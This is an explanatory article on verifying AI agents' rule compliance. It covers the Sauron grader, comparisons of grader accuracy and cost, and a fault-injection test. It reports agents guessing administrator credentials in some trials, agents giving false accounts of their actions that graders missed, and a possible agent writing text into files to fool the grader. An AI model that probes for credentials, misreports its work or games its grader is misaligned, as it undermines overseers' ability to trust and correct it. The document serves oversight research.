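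Prevention works best when the forbidden action needs its own tool or permission and the agent has no other way to perform it. When permitted and forbidden deletions use the same command, it is hard to block only the forbidden ones. Restrictions can also block legitimate work, such as a change the user requested to a table's structure. On simple control tasks, restrictions lowered success by at most 9 points where the researchers could measure the effect.

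Requests that the system refuses are still worth recording. In a task where the planted password would have helped, no agent found it, but agents guessed administrator identities in 127 of 288 trials. The databases rejected every guess, so comparing the data before and after would not have shown these attempts.

### How Sauron uses both the state and the trajectory

Programs can check many of these records, but some rules require judgment, such as deciding whether a user's reply amounted to permission. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* describes Sauron, a grader that uses language models to investigate the final state and the trajectory. It checks whether the agent met each criterion on a list.

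In the paper's example, a user asks a personal assistant to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. Three of the criteria need different evidence:

- The stored savings goal is $20,000. Sauron can read this in the final state.
- The Amazon total in the report matches the account data. The report says $1,147, but the trajectory shows that the account data came to $1,832.48, so the agent failed this criterion.
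- The agent consulted the Chase bank account before it reported the total. Only the trajectory can settle this.

Sauron grades an attempt in four steps:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence.
2. For each group, an investigator model searches the state and the trajectory, retrieving a limited amount at a time. It proposes factual claims and gives the location of the evidence for each.
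3. A separate check retrieves that evidence. A program checks simple facts, such as a stored number. For claims that need interpretation, a model receives only the claim and the cited evidence, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it.
4. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion, and Sauron accepts it only if verified claims support it. It saves those claims with the verdict so that a person can review them.

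The researchers tested Sauron on 100 episodes in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked with simulated personal data. Two people judged each of the 2,586 criteria. They agreed on 95%, and a senior annotator decided the rest. The agent failed about 30% of the criteria. The researchers classed 411 criteria as about process, such as whether the agent used a required source or did its work in the right order.

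They measured the graders by F1, which combines two rates. Precision *P* is the share of criteria a grader marked as failed that the agent really had failed. Recall *R* is the share of failed criteria that the grader found. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is 1 for a perfect grader. The table gives the results when every grader used GPT-5.6 Sol as its main model.

| Grader | Evidence besides the final response | F1 on process | F1 on outcomes | Cost of 100 episodes |
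|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and trajectory | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
| Archipelago | State before and after | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trajectory | 0.82 | 0.46 | $235 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |

### Why a grader without the trajectory still scored 0.90

Gandalf's score on process criteria looks too high for a grader that had no record of the process. This is partly because some of the actions these criteria cover leave evidence in the final state. A grader can also sometimes infer what happened from the agent's final response. For example, if the agent says it couldn't reach the bank account, Gandalf can reasonably conclude that the agent never consulted it. The 411 process criteria are therefore not limited to rules that can be broken without a trace.

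F1 also depends on how often the agent fails. If the agent fails a share *q* of the criteria, a grader that marks every criterion as failed has an F1 of 2*q*/(1 + *q*), or 0.46 when *q* is 0.3. If the agent failed process criteria more often than outcome criteria, graders would tend to score higher on process. This could help explain why Autorubric, which was given only the final response, did better on process than on outcomes.

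The difference between 0.97 and 0.90 doesn't measure the value of the trajectory alone, because Sauron and Gandalf also differ in how they search for and check evidence. Agent-as-a-Judge had the trajectory and still did worse than Gandalf. But averaged over eight models, Sauron led Gandalf by 0.07 on process criteria and only 0.01 on outcomes, as one would expect if the trajectory helped.

The researchers also removed Sauron's access to the trajectory and changed nothing else. Its F1 on a set of 860 criteria fell by 0.15, the largest drop from any change they tried. This is stronger evidence, but about 40% of the set came from a test with artificial faults, many of which were visible only in the trajectory.

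### Faults that access to the trajectory did not reveal

For the fault test, the researchers edited recorded episodes to make 637 pairs, each with one faulty version and one clean control. To create a fault, they might remove a successful tool call, add a claim about something the agent never did, or insert an unrequested message to an outsider. They also gave Gandalf and Autorubric the full trajectory in a second round.

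| Grader | Faulty versions judged correctly | Clean versions judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric with the trajectory | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf with the trajectory | 74% | 7% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% |

Without the trajectory, Gandalf could barely distinguish the faulty versions from the clean ones, so its score of 0.90 on ordinary episodes gives little assurance that it would catch an agent that hides what it did. Inferring an agent's actions from its final response is unreliable when that response is false, as it was in some of these faults.

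Gandalf did much better with the trajectory, but it still missed about a quarter of the faults. It did worst where the state and the trajectory conflicted. In one kind of fault, a tool reported a value that was missing from the final state. Gandalf had both sources but flagged clean versions slightly more often than faulty ones, so a grader has to compare the sources as well as have access to them. Sauron made no mistakes on this kind of fault.

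Sauron did worst when the fault was a tool call in the wrong order. Its detection rate for those faults exceeded its false-alarm rate by 69 percentage points, compared with 100 for Autorubric when it was given the trajectory. Many permission rules depend on whether the agent asked before it acted, so a short program that compares the two times in the log would be a better choice for them.

The team that built Sauron also designed the fault test, and all the episodes came from one agent. The paper acknowledges that edited recordings don't show how well Sauron would work against an agent trained to exploit it. Such an agent might, for example, write text into a file to persuade the grader that it had followed the rules.

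### The cost and errors of judging

At the prices in the table, Sauron costs about $3 per episode, so grading 100,000 training attempts would cost roughly $300,000. A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would reduce that to about $8,000, with an F1 of 0.93 on process criteria instead of 0.97. A program that checks single actions, like the one used for the penalties in Li and Shi's training experiments, costs far less to run, so it makes sense to use a language model only for the rules that a program can't check.

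Sauron's judgments differed from the human annotators' on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. All but three of these differences were over how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. For example, under one criterion, any modification was unwanted except a requested update to MEMORY.md, and the agent had also written to a dated file in the memory folder. Sauron counted this as a violation and the annotators didn't, which is a dispute that more logging wouldn't resolve but a more precise rule would.

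### Requirements that must remain unchecked

Sometimes the grader has no evidence about whether the agent followed a rule and no way to get any. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the grader receives only the patched repository, so if the user also banned web searches, it couldn't check whether the agent complied. Someone writing a grader might instead reject any patch that closely resembles the official fix, but this would also reject patches from agents that worked out the same fix themselves.

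Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a system for writing verifiers. Its instructions begin with a list of the evidence the verifier will receive. If nothing on the list can show whether an agent met a requirement, Veritas must declare the requirement unchecked. The developer then knows that a pass doesn't cover that requirement and can add a log, remove the search tool, or accept the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also added Veritas's mechanisms to Claude Code, which raised its agreement with the official Terminal-Bench verdicts from 0.24 to 0.59. This is weak evidence for the rule about unchecked requirements, because the mechanisms include other instructions, and coding agents without the mechanisms often failed to deliver a verifier on that benchmark.

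Sauron instead marks undecidable criteria as failed and notes that evidence is missing. This is a cautious choice for an evaluation that people will review, but it can cause problems in training. If an attempt must meet every criterion to pass, one undecidable criterion makes every attempt fail, and the agent learns nothing from the group. If Sauron reaches its search limit only on long attempts, training will favour short ones, whether or not they followed the rules. Declaring a requirement unchecked avoids both problems, but the agent can then break the rule without losing reward.
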